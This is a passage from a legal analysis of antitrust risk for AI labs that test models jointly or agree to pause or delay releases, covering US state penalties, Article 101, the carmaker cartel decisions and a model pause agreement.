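No court appears to have decided how to count violations for the new Cartwright Act penalty. Defendants will argue that an agreement is one violation for each company that joined it, which is how courts usually count conspiracies. The state might count every renewal or every sale as a separate violation. Courts have allowed higher counts under California's consumer laws. In *People v. Superior Court* (1973), a case about false statements by encyclopaedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person deceived, not one for each false statement.

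Suppose four labs in a notified venture unreasonably restrain competition. Each lab has 100,000 subscribers in California, and every subscriber overpays by $30. The customers lose $12 million in total, which is the most they can recover before interest and fees.

If the state wins a full Cartwright Act penalty for one violation by each lab, the labs owe another $4 million. If the court also counts each subscriber as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum penalty under that law is 400,000 times $2,500, or $1 billion. A sensible court would not award that much for a $12 million loss, because judges must consider factors such as the seriousness of the conduct and the defendant's assets, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. But even $20 per subscriber would add $8 million, bringing the penalties to $12 million. With $12 million in damages, the labs would owe twice the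 loss, even though they had notified the venture.

A judge may set the amount of the penalties without a jury. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* describes a suit by Texas and other states over Google's advertising business, in which a federal judge held that the states could have a jury decide whether Google was liable on several state-law claims, but not how large the penalties should be.

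### Restitution, disgorgement and injunctions

An attorney general can also ask for restitution, which returns money to the customers who lost it, or disgorgement, which takes the defendant's unlawful profit. Restitution of an overcharge is usually about the same as actual damages, so the Act's limit would seldom matter unless customers received both, and a court would normally subtract one from the other.

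Disgorgement can exceed the customers' loss. If unlawful conduct cost customers $12 million but earned the labs $15 million, perhaps because it also drove away a rival, the state could ask for all $15 million. New York's highest court held in *People v. Greenberg* (2016) that the attorney general can seek disgorgement under a general statute against repeated fraud or illegality. Section 4303(c) might still apply if a court treated the extra $3 million as damages, but a payment based on the defendant's gain is hard to describe that way.

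The Act does not limit state injunctions, except by requiring courts to judge protected conduct under the rule of reason. An injunction can matter more than money, since a state that objects to a joint project usually wants the companies to stop.

### Which state laws are "similar"

Most states also have a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act's definition of federal antitrust law includes section 5 of the FTC Act only where it concerns unfair methods of competition, which leaves out that section's ban on deceptive practices. This suggests that a state law is "similar" where it forbids restraints on competition but not where it forbids deceiving customers.

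Whether the National Cooperative Research and Production Act's protections apply to a state claim depends on the conduct alleged, not the name of the state statute. Nebraska's Consumer Protection Act bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade in almost the same words as the Sherman Act, so both of the federal Act's protections should apply to a claim under that ban. Neither should apply to a claim that a lab falsely advertised its safety scores.

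State courts have disagreed about whether consumer laws reach antitrust conduct. In the 1990s, shoppers in several states alleged that makers of infant formula had fixed prices. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Abbott Laboratories v. Segura* (1995) that indirect purchasers could not use the state's consumer law to bring claims that its antitrust law barred. A Florida appeals court allowed such a suit a year later in *Mack v. Bristol-Myers Squibb*. If the Florida shoppers had been suing a notified venture, section 4303(c) should still have limited their damages, because it covers any state law that provides damages for conduct similar to what the antitrust laws forbid. Section 4302 covers only state laws that are themselves similar to the antitrust laws, so the shoppers would have had a stronger argument that the rule of reason did not apply.

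California's Unfair Competition Law is the hardest to classify, because it forbids almost any "unfair" conduct. A state appeals court held in *Chavez v. Whirlpool* (2001) that conduct cannot be unfair to consumers if it is reasonable under antitrust law. But in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld an injunction against Apple's limits on what app developers could tell users about other ways to pay, even though Epic had lost its federal antitrust claims. A research venture could therefore win under the rule of reason and still have to change its conduct. The venture would argue that the Unfair Competition Law is "similar" to federal antitrust law whenever a plaintiff uses it to protect competition. That seems right, but California courts have not settled the point.

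### Nebraska's case against the truck makers

In November 2024, Nebraska and two fuel industry groups sued the four truck manufacturers and their trade association in a Nebraska court over the Clean Truck Partnership, which the FTC also investigated. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleged that the manufacturers had agreed to sell fewer diesel and petrol trucks and to charge more for them.

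Nebraska had not adopted California's truck rules, but the state argued that the manufacturers would cut output there anyway because they had promised to push sales of zero-emission trucks as far as they reasonably could, both in states that had adopted the rules and in states that "will adopt" them. Even if the manufacturers did not cut output in Nebraska, the state argued, lower output elsewhere would raise prices nationwide, and the companies would use higher prices for diesel trucks to pay for their electric ones. A 2023 federal estimate put the cost of a battery-powered heavy truck at $457,500 and a conventional one at $160,000, which means few buyers would switch to avoid a price increase.

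Nebraska alleged that the agreement was illegal per se or, in the alternative, unreasonable under the rule of reason. It also alleged that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves before dealing with California, since they all signed on 28 June 2023 and California signed a week later. Nebraska asked the court to declare the partnership void nationwide and to forbid the companies to reduce output or raise prices in Nebraska because of it. It did not ask for damages. Truck buyers in the state are generally indirect purchasers because they buy from dealers, but that hardly mattered for an injunction.

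The parties ended the case in August 2025, before any ruling on the merits. In the Nebraska Attorney General's *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025), the manufacturers denied that the partnership had ever affected prices or the supply of trucks. They argued that California's regulations had bound each of them separately, so the agreement had changed nothing. That is a good defence for the period when the regulations were in force, but a weaker one for the promise to obey them whatever the courts decided, because the regulations could not require that.

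The dispute ended after Congress and the president revoked the waivers behind California's regulations. The parties then agreed that federal law preempted the regulations and that the partnership was void, but no court held that federal law preempted Nebraska's antitrust claims. After *ARC America*, a defendant would struggle to show that federal antitrust law alone preempts state antitrust law. A federal AI statute that expressly overrode state law might preempt state antitrust claims, depending on its wording.

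The dismissal was with prejudice, so Nebraska cannot bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own costs, and the manufacturers admitted nothing. But they had faced a lawsuit in Nebraska over an agreement with the government of California. AI labs that made a safety agreement with one state's approval could likewise be sued in another state.

### Texas v. BlackRock

A week after Nebraska sued the truck makers, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in federal court. The three companies manage funds that own large stakes in American coal producers. Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises the states' claim that the companies used those stakes together to make the producers mine less coal and so raised its price. The states relied on federal antitrust law and the antitrust laws of Texas, Montana and West Virginia. They asked for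 damages, civil penalties and an order that could force the companies to sell shares.

When the judge ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in August 2025, the case had thirteen plaintiff states. He allowed the federal antitrust claims to continue, but accounts conflict on the state antitrust claims. According to the database, he dismissed them, but Legal Newsline reports that he dismissed only claims under Louisiana and Nebraska consumer laws. Legal Newsline's account seems more likely because state antitrust law usually follows federal law, so a plausible federal claim normally supports keeping the matching state claim.

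The judge also let some states pursue deception claims against BlackRock under the consumer laws of Texas, Montana, Iowa and Nebraska. They allege that BlackRock told investors certain funds would pursue only financial returns while it was also using those funds to advance climate goals. Such a claim does not depend on harm to competition, so the Act's rule of reason would not help a research venture defend against it.

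#### The defendants' answers

The companies' main defense is that they never agreed to limit output. They had joined climate groups and voted their shares, but they argue that several investors can have innocent reasons for doing similar things at about the same time. The judge found the states' circumstantial evidence sufficient at this stage. He cited the companies' joining a climate initiative within the same period and what he called their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change".

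That last point poses a risk for AI companies. If several labs each decide independently to delay a model because they sincerely believe it is too dangerous, a plaintiff could still cite their shared belief, together with joint statements and meetings, as evidence of an agreement. The ruling decided only that the states' allegations were plausible, and the defendants may still win at trial.

Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case, includes two further answers from the companies. BlackRock says coal production fell because power stations had been buying less coal for years. BlackRock and State Street also asked the judge in March 2026 to remove claims based on electricity prices. Power stations buy the coal and households buy the electricity, so the companies argue that the link runs through "multiple intervening markets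 and countless nonparties". This resembles the problem in *Illinois Brick*, but the loss is even harder to trace because electricity is a different product from coal.

Michigan did not get as far as Texas did. According to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*, a federal judge in September 2026 dismissed the state's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to delay the move to renewable energy, ruling that the allegations did not amount to valid antitrust claims. Labs that signed a written pause term would have much more trouble denying an agreement than the defendants in either case, because the state could produce the contract.

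#### Where the case stands

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and, for five years, not to press companies to cut carbon emissions. It also agreed to leave one investor group and stay out of organisations that set emissions targets. A similar settlement could bar an AI lab from safety groups that ask members to limit training, even if no court had ruled such limits illegal.

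BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, and in May 2026 they were still urging the judge to narrow it. Politics may affect the outcome. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, dropped several prominent lawsuits in November (Koski, 2026, *Texas AG Ken Paxton drops several high-profile lawsuits*). His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all the suits Paxton filed, according to *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026). If Texas withdrew from the coal case, the other twelve states could continue without it.

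## Exposure under foreign competition law

A notification under the Act has no effect outside the United States. This makes little difference to damages in Europe, where courts already award only actual losses. The greater danger there is a fine, which in the European Union can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU also has its own exemption for joint research, which covers some clauses that the American Act excludes, but competitors with a large share of the market cannot use it.

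### Agreements made in another country

Most competition authorities apply their law to agreements that affect their own markets, wherever the companies signed them. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), producers from Finland, the United States, Canada and elsewhere had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European papermakers. The EU's Court of Justice held that European law applied because the producers had carried out the agreement by selling in Europe. The Court later annulled most of the findings against them for lack of evidence, but its ruling on jurisdiction stands.

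Some of the American producers belonged to an export association exempt from American antitrust law under the Webb-Pomerene Act. The Court saw no conflict, because that Act allowed companies to form such associations but did not require them to. An AI lab that pointed to its notification would get the same answer, since the National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not require anyone to form a research venture.

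In *Intel v. Commission* (2017), the Court also accepted jurisdiction over foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in Europe. A lab that sells model access to European customers would probably meet either test if an agreement affected what it offered them. Felstead reports that labs worry about foreign as well as American regulators, and that worry is justified at least on the question of jurisdiction.

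### How Article 101 works

The main EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers decisions by trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. Its examples of prohibited conduct include limiting "technical development", a phrase that has no counterpart in the Sherman Act.

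Article 101(3) allows an agreement that would otherwise be illegal if the companies prove that it:

- improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
- contains only restrictions that are indispensable to that benefit;
- leaves competition in a substantial part of the market.

If an agreement restricts competition "by object", the authority does not have to prove that it had any effect. This resembles the American per se rule, except that defendants can still try to justify the agreement under Article 101(3), though they rarely succeed. Another line of cases tolerates some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional ethics, but the Court held in *European Superleague Company* (2023) that this exception does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object. Labs that made such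 an agreement for safety reasons would therefore have to satisfy all four conditions of Article 101(3), probably by arguing that customers got safer models and that the labs could not have achieved the same result by deciding separately.

### The EU research exemption

The European Commission enforces Article 101 and issues block exemptions, which are regulations that exempt categories of agreement under Article 101(3). Companies can rely on one without filing anything. The current exemption for research, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), covers joint research, research that one company pays another to do, and joint exploitation of the results. It is valid from 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines*.

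#### Market share and duration

Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined market share is no more than 25 per cent when they sign, as Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023) explains. The relevant market is the one for products that the research could improve or replace. Three labs with shares of 11, 8 and 5 per cent would qualify because their combined share is 24 per cent. If a fourth lab with 3 per cent also joined at the start, the total would be 27 per cent and none of them would qualify. A company that does not yet sell a competing product still counts as a competitor if it would realistically be likely to enter the market within three years.

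Companies that do not compete can use the exemption whatever their market shares. If they also exploit the results together, the exemption lasts for seven years from the first sale. After that it continues only while their combined share of the market for the resulting products stays within 25 per cent.

A venture of all the leading AI labs would almost certainly exceed the limit. But the regulation treats companies as non-competitors for research that "is not closely related to a specific product", so a basic study of why models deceive people might still qualify. Joint testing of commercial models for jailbreaks probably would not, because it is meant to improve products the labs already sell.

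If an agreement falls outside the exemption, the members have to assess it themselves under Article 101, but it is not presumed illegal. The American Act gives ventures more protection on this point because it guarantees the rule of reason to protected ventures of any size.

#### Conditions and forbidden clauses

Members must give each other full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. They can charge for access, but not so much that the price effectively prevents it. Universities and companies that do research as a service can agree to use the results only for further research, an option that suits an outside testing firm.

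The exemption also has a list of "hardcore" restrictions, any one of which removes the exemption from the whole agreement, as Taylor Wessing (2023) pointed out shortly before the Commission adopted the regulation. Members may not stop each other from doing research in an unconnected field, or in the same or a connected field after the joint work ends. They may not limit output or sales, fix prices or agree on certain territories and customers, with exceptions for products that come from the joint work.

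The "excluded" restrictions have milder consequences, because only the clause containing the restriction loses the exemption. They cover promises not to challenge the validity of relevant patents after the research ends, and some promises not to license the results to outsiders.

### A clause that Europe requires and America excludes

Suppose the three AI developers from the earlier example build their monitor together but plan to sell their own versions separately. One of them has secret methods for labelling training data, and nobody can run the finished monitor without them. The EU exemption requires the agreement to include a clause giving the other two access to those methods, because they are indispensable for using the results. Section 4301(b)(3) excludes that clause from the American Act's protection, because sharing the methods does not help prevent misappropriation.

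The developers should usually include the clause, because without it the entire agreement would lose the European exemption. Including it would probably remove American protection only from the clause itself.

Other clauses for the same venture also fare differently. The table assumes that the developers are within the 25 per cent limit.

| Clause | American Act | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| No member develops its own monitor until the joint one is finished | Excluded by (3) | Can be exempt, because the ban ends with the joint work |
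| Engineers who saw a partner's secrets stay off rival monitors for six months after the project | Protected | Risky, because it limits research in the same field after the joint work |
| One member alone uses the monitor in medical products, and another alone in financial products | Doubtful under (4) | Can be exempt as a way of sharing out the exploitation of the results |
| Members limit sales of models they already offer | Excluded by (2) | Hardcore, so the whole agreement loses the exemption |

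The six-month rule is the difficult clause because it is among the safest in the American Act but may need defending in Europe. The developers could argue there that it restricts a few engineers and not the company's freedom to do research. A simple duty to keep the secrets confidential would avoid the argument.

### The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines

The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors, including agreements outside the R&D block exemption. Bristows' *The new EU R&D block exemption and guidelines* quotes a passage from them on agreements to "prevent or delay the market entry of products or technologies". The law firm regards the passage as little more than a clarification of the 2011 version, but it counts against a term that delays release. The block exemption regulation lists "a quicker launch" among the benefits that consumers can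 expect from joint research, so labs that agreed to launch later would have to point to a different benefit.

Bristows is less happy that the new guidelines are more cautious about research the members could not do independently. The old guidelines accepted that an agreement to do such research would not normally restrict competition, while the new ones start from whether the members have market power. Leading labs would have struggled to rely on the old wording for most safety research, since each can afford its own. It would have fitted a comparison of several labs' unreleased models much better, which no lab can do alone.

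### The car emissions decision

The Commission has applied Article 101 to carmakers that cooperated on cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed to limit how thoroughly they cleaned it. Diesel engines produce harmful nitrogen oxides, which carmakers can remove by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. A bigger tank takes up more space but lets a car use more of the fluid between refills and so clean the exhaust more thoroughly.

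Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about exhaust-cleaning systems that use AdBlue. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they shared their estimates of average AdBlue use. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required. The European Commission found that this conduct restricted competition by object because it limited technical development. According to its press release, which EACCNY's *Antitrust* reproduces, the Commission did not examine whether the cars met the legal emission limits, and it saw no sign that the companies had coordinated on the illegal devices that some carmakers used to cheat in official tests.

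In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. AI labs could hardly claim a reduction on that ground now.

The companies admitted their involvement and settled, so no court reviewed the reasoning. The Commission also dropped a second part of the case, about particle filters for petrol cars, because it did not have enough evidence.

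#### What the carmakers could do together

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter listing eight kinds of cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). Five of them have fairly close counterparts in AI safety.

| What the carmakers did together | Why officials did not object | Possible counterpart among AI labs |
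|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own cars | A shared monitor for which each lab chooses its own settings |
| Focused their joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint work on one safety method, with freedom to pursue others |
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | A minimum set of tests that any lab may exceed |
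| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | The approval covered only anonymous, aggregated data on demand | Planning a shared test facility from aggregated estimates |
| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | Joint comments on a proposed AI law |

The other three were a standard filler neck, quality standards for the fluid, and warnings telling drivers when to refill. Officials thought customers benefited from uniform warnings and probably did not choose a car based on its warning light. Tank size and cleaning performance raised a different issue because companies could compete on them.

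The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal Commission decision. But MLex reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said it would also serve as guidance for companies outside the cartel. The letter is reasonably good support for joint testing and shared tools, provided each lab stays free to do more than the others.

#### Legal minimums for AI

Felstead notes that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report to the authorities. A lab that meets those duties on its own has not agreed anything with its competitors. But if several labs agreed to do no more than Article 55 requires, they would be in much the same position as BMW and Volkswagen.

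In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, which is encouraging for joint tests, but the code does not exempt them from Article 101. Labs with an unusual plan can ask the Commission for informal guidance. In July 2025 it answered two such requests, one from port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and one from a group that planned to negotiate patent licences for carmakers.

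### The end-of-life vehicles cases

In April 2025 the Commission and the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) punished carmakers for a second agreement not to exceed a legal minimum, this one about what they would tell customers.

EU law required a minimum share of each car to be recyclable. It also entitled the last owner of a scrap car to hand it in free of charge, with manufacturers covering the cost if necessary. The European Commission found that 16 manufacturers and their trade association, ACEA, had colluded from May 2002 to September 2017. They agreed not to pay the businesses that dismantled old cars, and not to promote how recyclable their cars were or how much recycled material they contained.

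The Commission fined 15 of the manufacturers and ACEA a total of about €458 million. Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel and avoided a fine of about €35 million. The Commission reduced Renault's fine because the company had asked the others to exempt it from the ban on advertising recycled material, according to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*. All the companies admitted their part.

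#### The British decision

The clearest evidence is in the CMA's decision *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025). In 2011 Nissan advertised its electric Leaf as 99 per cent recyclable. According to a Jaguar Land Rover employee's email, the companies affirmed at a trade association meeting soon afterwards that they would declare only the legal figures of 85 per cent for reuse and recycling and 95 per cent for reuse and recovery. The following year the same employee worried that a proposed technical standard would create a "competitive battle zone". In 2017 another Jaguar Land Rover employee wrote of a "gentleman's agreement" not to publish figures on recycled materials.

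The companies' reasons resembled some given in AI safety. An Opel employee told the CMA that competition might have led to increasingly exaggerated claims, with somebody eventually reporting that more than 100 per cent of a car was recyclable. Recycling also seemed unimportant to customers. The CMA still held that the agreement restricted competition by object. It was enough that some buyers might have cared if they had known the figures, and that companies unable to advertise better performance might have had less reason to invest in it. The CMA reached this result even though the agreement also had other aims and the companies had no means of enforcing it.

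If AI labs promise each other not to advertise safety scores, an American court may well judge the agreement under the rule of reason. Given these decisions, European authorities would probably treat it as a restriction by object. The labs could instead agree on how to calculate the scores and let each member decide what to publish.

The CMA also counted companies as participants if they had attended meetings or received emails and never publicly distanced themselves from the arrangement. An engineer who dislikes a proposal at a safety meeting therefore has to object openly, because staying silent and ignoring the agreement later may not protect the company.

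Fines in the British case totalled £77,688,917. The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* lists the ten manufacturers and two trade bodies that paid them. During the investigation, BMW and Volkswagen argued that the CMA could not demand documents from their German parent companies. The Court of Appeal ruled for the CMA in January 2024, according to the CMA's case page. An American lab under investigation in Britain would probably face a similar demand.

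### The United Kingdom's exemption

The Competition Act 1998 prohibits restrictive agreements in nearly the same terms as Article 101. Since January 2023 the UK has had its own research exemption, with the same 25 per cent limit for competitors and the same seven-year period for joint exploitation.

The British version adds a test that the Commission considered for the EU but dropped. If members are competing to invent something new, at least three comparable research efforts must remain outside the venture. This test could matter more to AI labs than their market shares. Suppose only five organisations worldwide are working seriously on a new way to verify what a model has learned. If three of them form a venture, only two competing efforts remain, and the venture does not qualify.

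### China and Japan

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. Article 17 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or new products, which describes a development pause more closely than any of the eight American exclusions does. Article 20 allows agreements that improve technology or serve a public interest such as environmental protection or disaster relief. Companies relying on Article 20 must generally prove that the agreement does not seriously restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits.

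Fines under Chinese law range from 1 to 10 per cent of a company's sales in the previous year, and the law does not specify whether those are sales in China or worldwide. In the worst cases the authority can multiply a fine by two to five. It can also fine companies up to 3 million yuan for an agreement they never carried out, and responsible individuals up to 1 million yuan. American labs that do not offer their models in China have limited exposure, but a venture with a Chinese member would have to take Article 17 seriously.

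Japan is probably the most welcoming of these jurisdictions for safety research. Under the Japan Fair Trade Commission's guidelines on joint research, a venture of competitors usually raises no problem if their combined market share is 20 per cent or less, and a larger share does not by itself create one. Companies often cannot manage research on environmental and safety measures alone because of the cost and risk, and the commission thinks an antitrust problem is unlikely in such cases.

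The Japanese guidelines generally let members ban separate research on the same subject while the joint project lasts. A ban that covers other subjects, or continues long after the project ends, is likely to be illegal. The two-year ban on rival monitors would therefore have a better chance under the Japanese guidelines than under paragraph (3) of the American Act.

Japan also applies its law to agreements made abroad. In 2017 its Supreme Court upheld a penalty against a Malaysian subsidiary of Samsung SDI for fixing the price of television tubes. The tube makers had colluded in South-East Asia and delivered the tubes to factories there, but Japanese television makers had negotiated the purchases. The usual penalty is 10 per cent of the affected sales, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

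### Fines, damages and void clauses

The EU caps fines at 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission calculates a fine by taking up to 30 per cent of the company's yearly European sales of the affected products and multiplying it by the number of years the company took part. In cartel cases it adds a further 15 to 25 per cent of one year's sales. Suppose a lab has €1 billion of affected sales a year and took part for three years, and the Commission uses 16 per cent for both steps. The fine would be €480 million plus €160 million, or €640 million. If the lab's worldwide turnover were €5 billion, the cap would reduce the fine to €500 million. The UK has the same 10 per cent cap.

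The EU does not fine or imprison individuals under Article 101, but the UK can imprison them for up to five years for certain cartels, including agreements to limit supply or production. Individuals do not commit this offence if the companies publish prescribed details of their arrangement before carrying it out, so publishing a British safety agreement in advance would reduce its legal risk. Publication does not protect the companies from fines.

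Customers can also sue. A Commission decision is binding proof of the violation in national courts, and judges do not reduce damages to account for a fine the company has already paid. Under a 2014 directive, victims recover their actual loss, lost profits and interest, but not multiple damages. Indirect purchasers can claim, and a defendant can reduce a direct purchaser's damages by proving that the purchaser passed the overcharge on. If three labs overcharged a software company by €10 million and its customers bore €7 million of it, the company would recover €3 million and its customers €7 million. Under American law, the company alone could recover the whole overcharge. A defendant in a European case that pays more than its share can also make the other members contribute, a right that the US Supreme Court refused to create in *Texas Industries*.

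Article 101(2) makes a prohibited clause void from the start, without any decision by the Commission. The rest of the contract survives if a court can separate it from the void clause. Suppose two labs promise to delay their next models until an outside test is complete, and one launches early. If the promise infringes Article 101, the other cannot enforce it in a European court or recover damages for the breach. Private arbitration does not reliably avoid this problem, because the Court of Justice held in *Eco Swiss v. Benetton* (1999) that a national court must annul an arbitration award that conflicts with Article 101 if its own law lets it annul awards that violate public policy.

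## Joint release and pause terms tested against the Act

AI labs can test their models together under the Act's protection. If they also promise each other to delay releases or stop training, the Act does not protect those promises, and their legality depends on ordinary antitrust law. Courts applying that law have usually rejected safety as a reason for competitors to compete less.

### What labs and researchers have proposed

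In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous ability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

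Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, all use one auditor whose tests would trigger the pauses, or be legally required to pause. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the antitrust risk grows with the strength of the commitment, so a voluntary pause raises little concern and a formal agreement raises a lot.

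In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. The company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

The next month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to a complaint summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

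On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for industry-wide limits on the rate of progress. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. A waiver for conversations would not cover a slowdown the labs later agreed on.

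### A model agreement in seven clauses

Suppose labs A, B and C sell most of the advanced AI models in the United States. They form a venture to test models for dangerous abilities and file a timely notification that describes every clause of their agreement. The table shows how the Act would probably treat each clause.

| Clause | Exclusion that applies | Does detrebling survive? |
|---|---|---|
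| Each lab lets the others test its new models before launch | None for the tests. Paragraph (1) for launch plans that testers do not need | Yes, for the tests |
| Each lab reports serious incidents within 72 hours | None for technical warnings. Paragraph (3) if the lab must also hand over its own fix | Yes, for the warnings |
| No lab releases a model until the others have had 30 days to test it | Paragraph (2) | No |
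| If one lab's model fails, all three stop training models of similar or greater ability | Paragraph (3), or (6) where the training is production | No |
| An outside auditor runs the tests and decides when pauses start and end | None for the tests. Paragraphs (2), (3) and (6) for the power to stop releases and training | Only for the tests |
| A lab that breaks a promise pays $50 million and loses access to the tests for a year | The same as for the promise it broke | Only if that promise is protected |
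| If a monitor that the labs are training together fails, they stop training it | None | Yes. If the training is production, the conditions on location and nationality also apply |

#### Shared tests and incident notices

A customer who challenged the shared tests would argue that they show each lab what its rivals will sell next. The labs would answer that they need to find dangers before they release a model. The labs have the better argument, because these tests are the research the venture was formed to do.

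The incident notices carry a similar risk, since B and C can infer that A will probably launch late if they receive a report that its model failed. A notice has little value unless it describes what went wrong, but it can omit A's new schedule. Sharing fixes should be voluntary. A duty to share a fix that A developed alone would probably fall under paragraph (3), which excludes duties to share developments from outside the venture.

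#### The waiting period

The labs' best argument for the waiting period is that nobody can test a model before release if its owner has already released it, so the clause is part of the test method and has little to do with marketing. That would be persuasive if paragraph (2) had a "reasonably required" standard, but it has none. A customer could point out that the clause sets the earliest day on which a lab may offer a product.

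The labs could redraft the clause so that each promises to hand over a model 30 days before its planned launch but remains free to launch at any time. The venture could then publish a list of models that had completed the tests. This version has a fair chance of staying within the Act's protection because it governs access to the tests and does not restrict sales. But it would not stop a lab from launching early, which the labs probably wanted the waiting period to prevent.

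Labs may also want a release term for reasons unrelated to testing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a plan to offer new models only to trusted partners at first. This would slow down Chinese companies that train models on the answers of American models (distillation). The plan would fail if one American lab sold a comparable model without restrictions, so the labs would have to coordinate. Paragraph (2) excludes that agreement too, even if its purpose is good.

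#### The training pause

Suppose A's model fails a test because it can help design a pathogen. B and C then have to stop training, even though their own models have passed every test. A customer's best argument is that the clause holds back products nobody has shown to be dangerous. The labs would reply that models trained in similar ways tend to develop similar abilities, and that A might hide a failure if reporting it meant falling behind. These are serious reasons, but the only justification paragraph (3) allows is preventing misappropriation, and paragraph (6) allows no justification.

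The labs might still invoke the misappropriation exception. A's report could reveal how its model acquired the ability, and B could misuse that information to build a stronger model. That risk would support a rule against using the report in commercial training, but not a halt to all training.

#### The auditor and the penalties

The labs might argue that each signed a contract only with the auditor and promised its rivals nothing. Felstead considers this version easier to defend than a direct agreement, but points out that one lab's failure would still reduce another's output.

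Courts can also treat separate contracts as one agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge a minimum price. Each letter named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had agreed with one another, because each knew that the plan depended on the others taking part. If A, B and C signed identical contracts that took effect only when all three had signed, a plaintiff would have much the same evidence of an agreement among them.

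The labs would defend the penalties by arguing that, without them, whichever lab broke the promise first would benefit. But a penalty large enough to deter a breach also shows how much competition the promise suppresses. If B could earn an extra $4 million a day by launching 30 days early, it would gain $120 million, so a $50 million penalty would not stop it. The labs would need a penalty above $120 million, and a plaintiff could obtain the calculation behind it. Courts also refuse to enforce promises that violate the Sherman Act, so A could not collect the penalty if the pause were illegal.

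Cutting a lab off from the tests raises a separate problem. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It left the per se rule available for groups that have market power or control something rivals need to compete. If business customers began to require the venture's tests, the expelled lab could argue that it needed them to compete.

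#### A pause on a joint model

The Act clearly protects only the pause on the monitor that the labs are training together. Members may decide how much the venture itself produces, and the limits in paragraph (3) concern research outside the venture. Paragraph (2) would exclude an agreement not to sell the finished monitor from protection, though its licensing exception might cover a decision not to license the technology.

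The labs might move all their main models into the venture so that every pause would concern a joint product. They could cite *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that two oil companies could set a single price for the petrol their joint venture sold. But those companies had stopped competing in that market, and regulators had approved their venture. A customer would argue that the labs' venture was a merger of competitors. The government could challenge it under section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

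### Whether a pause is an output restriction

Without the Act's protection, the labs would first have to avoid the per se rule. Felstead warns that a pause looks like an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is ordinarily illegal per se. He quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) for that rule, although the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in that case.

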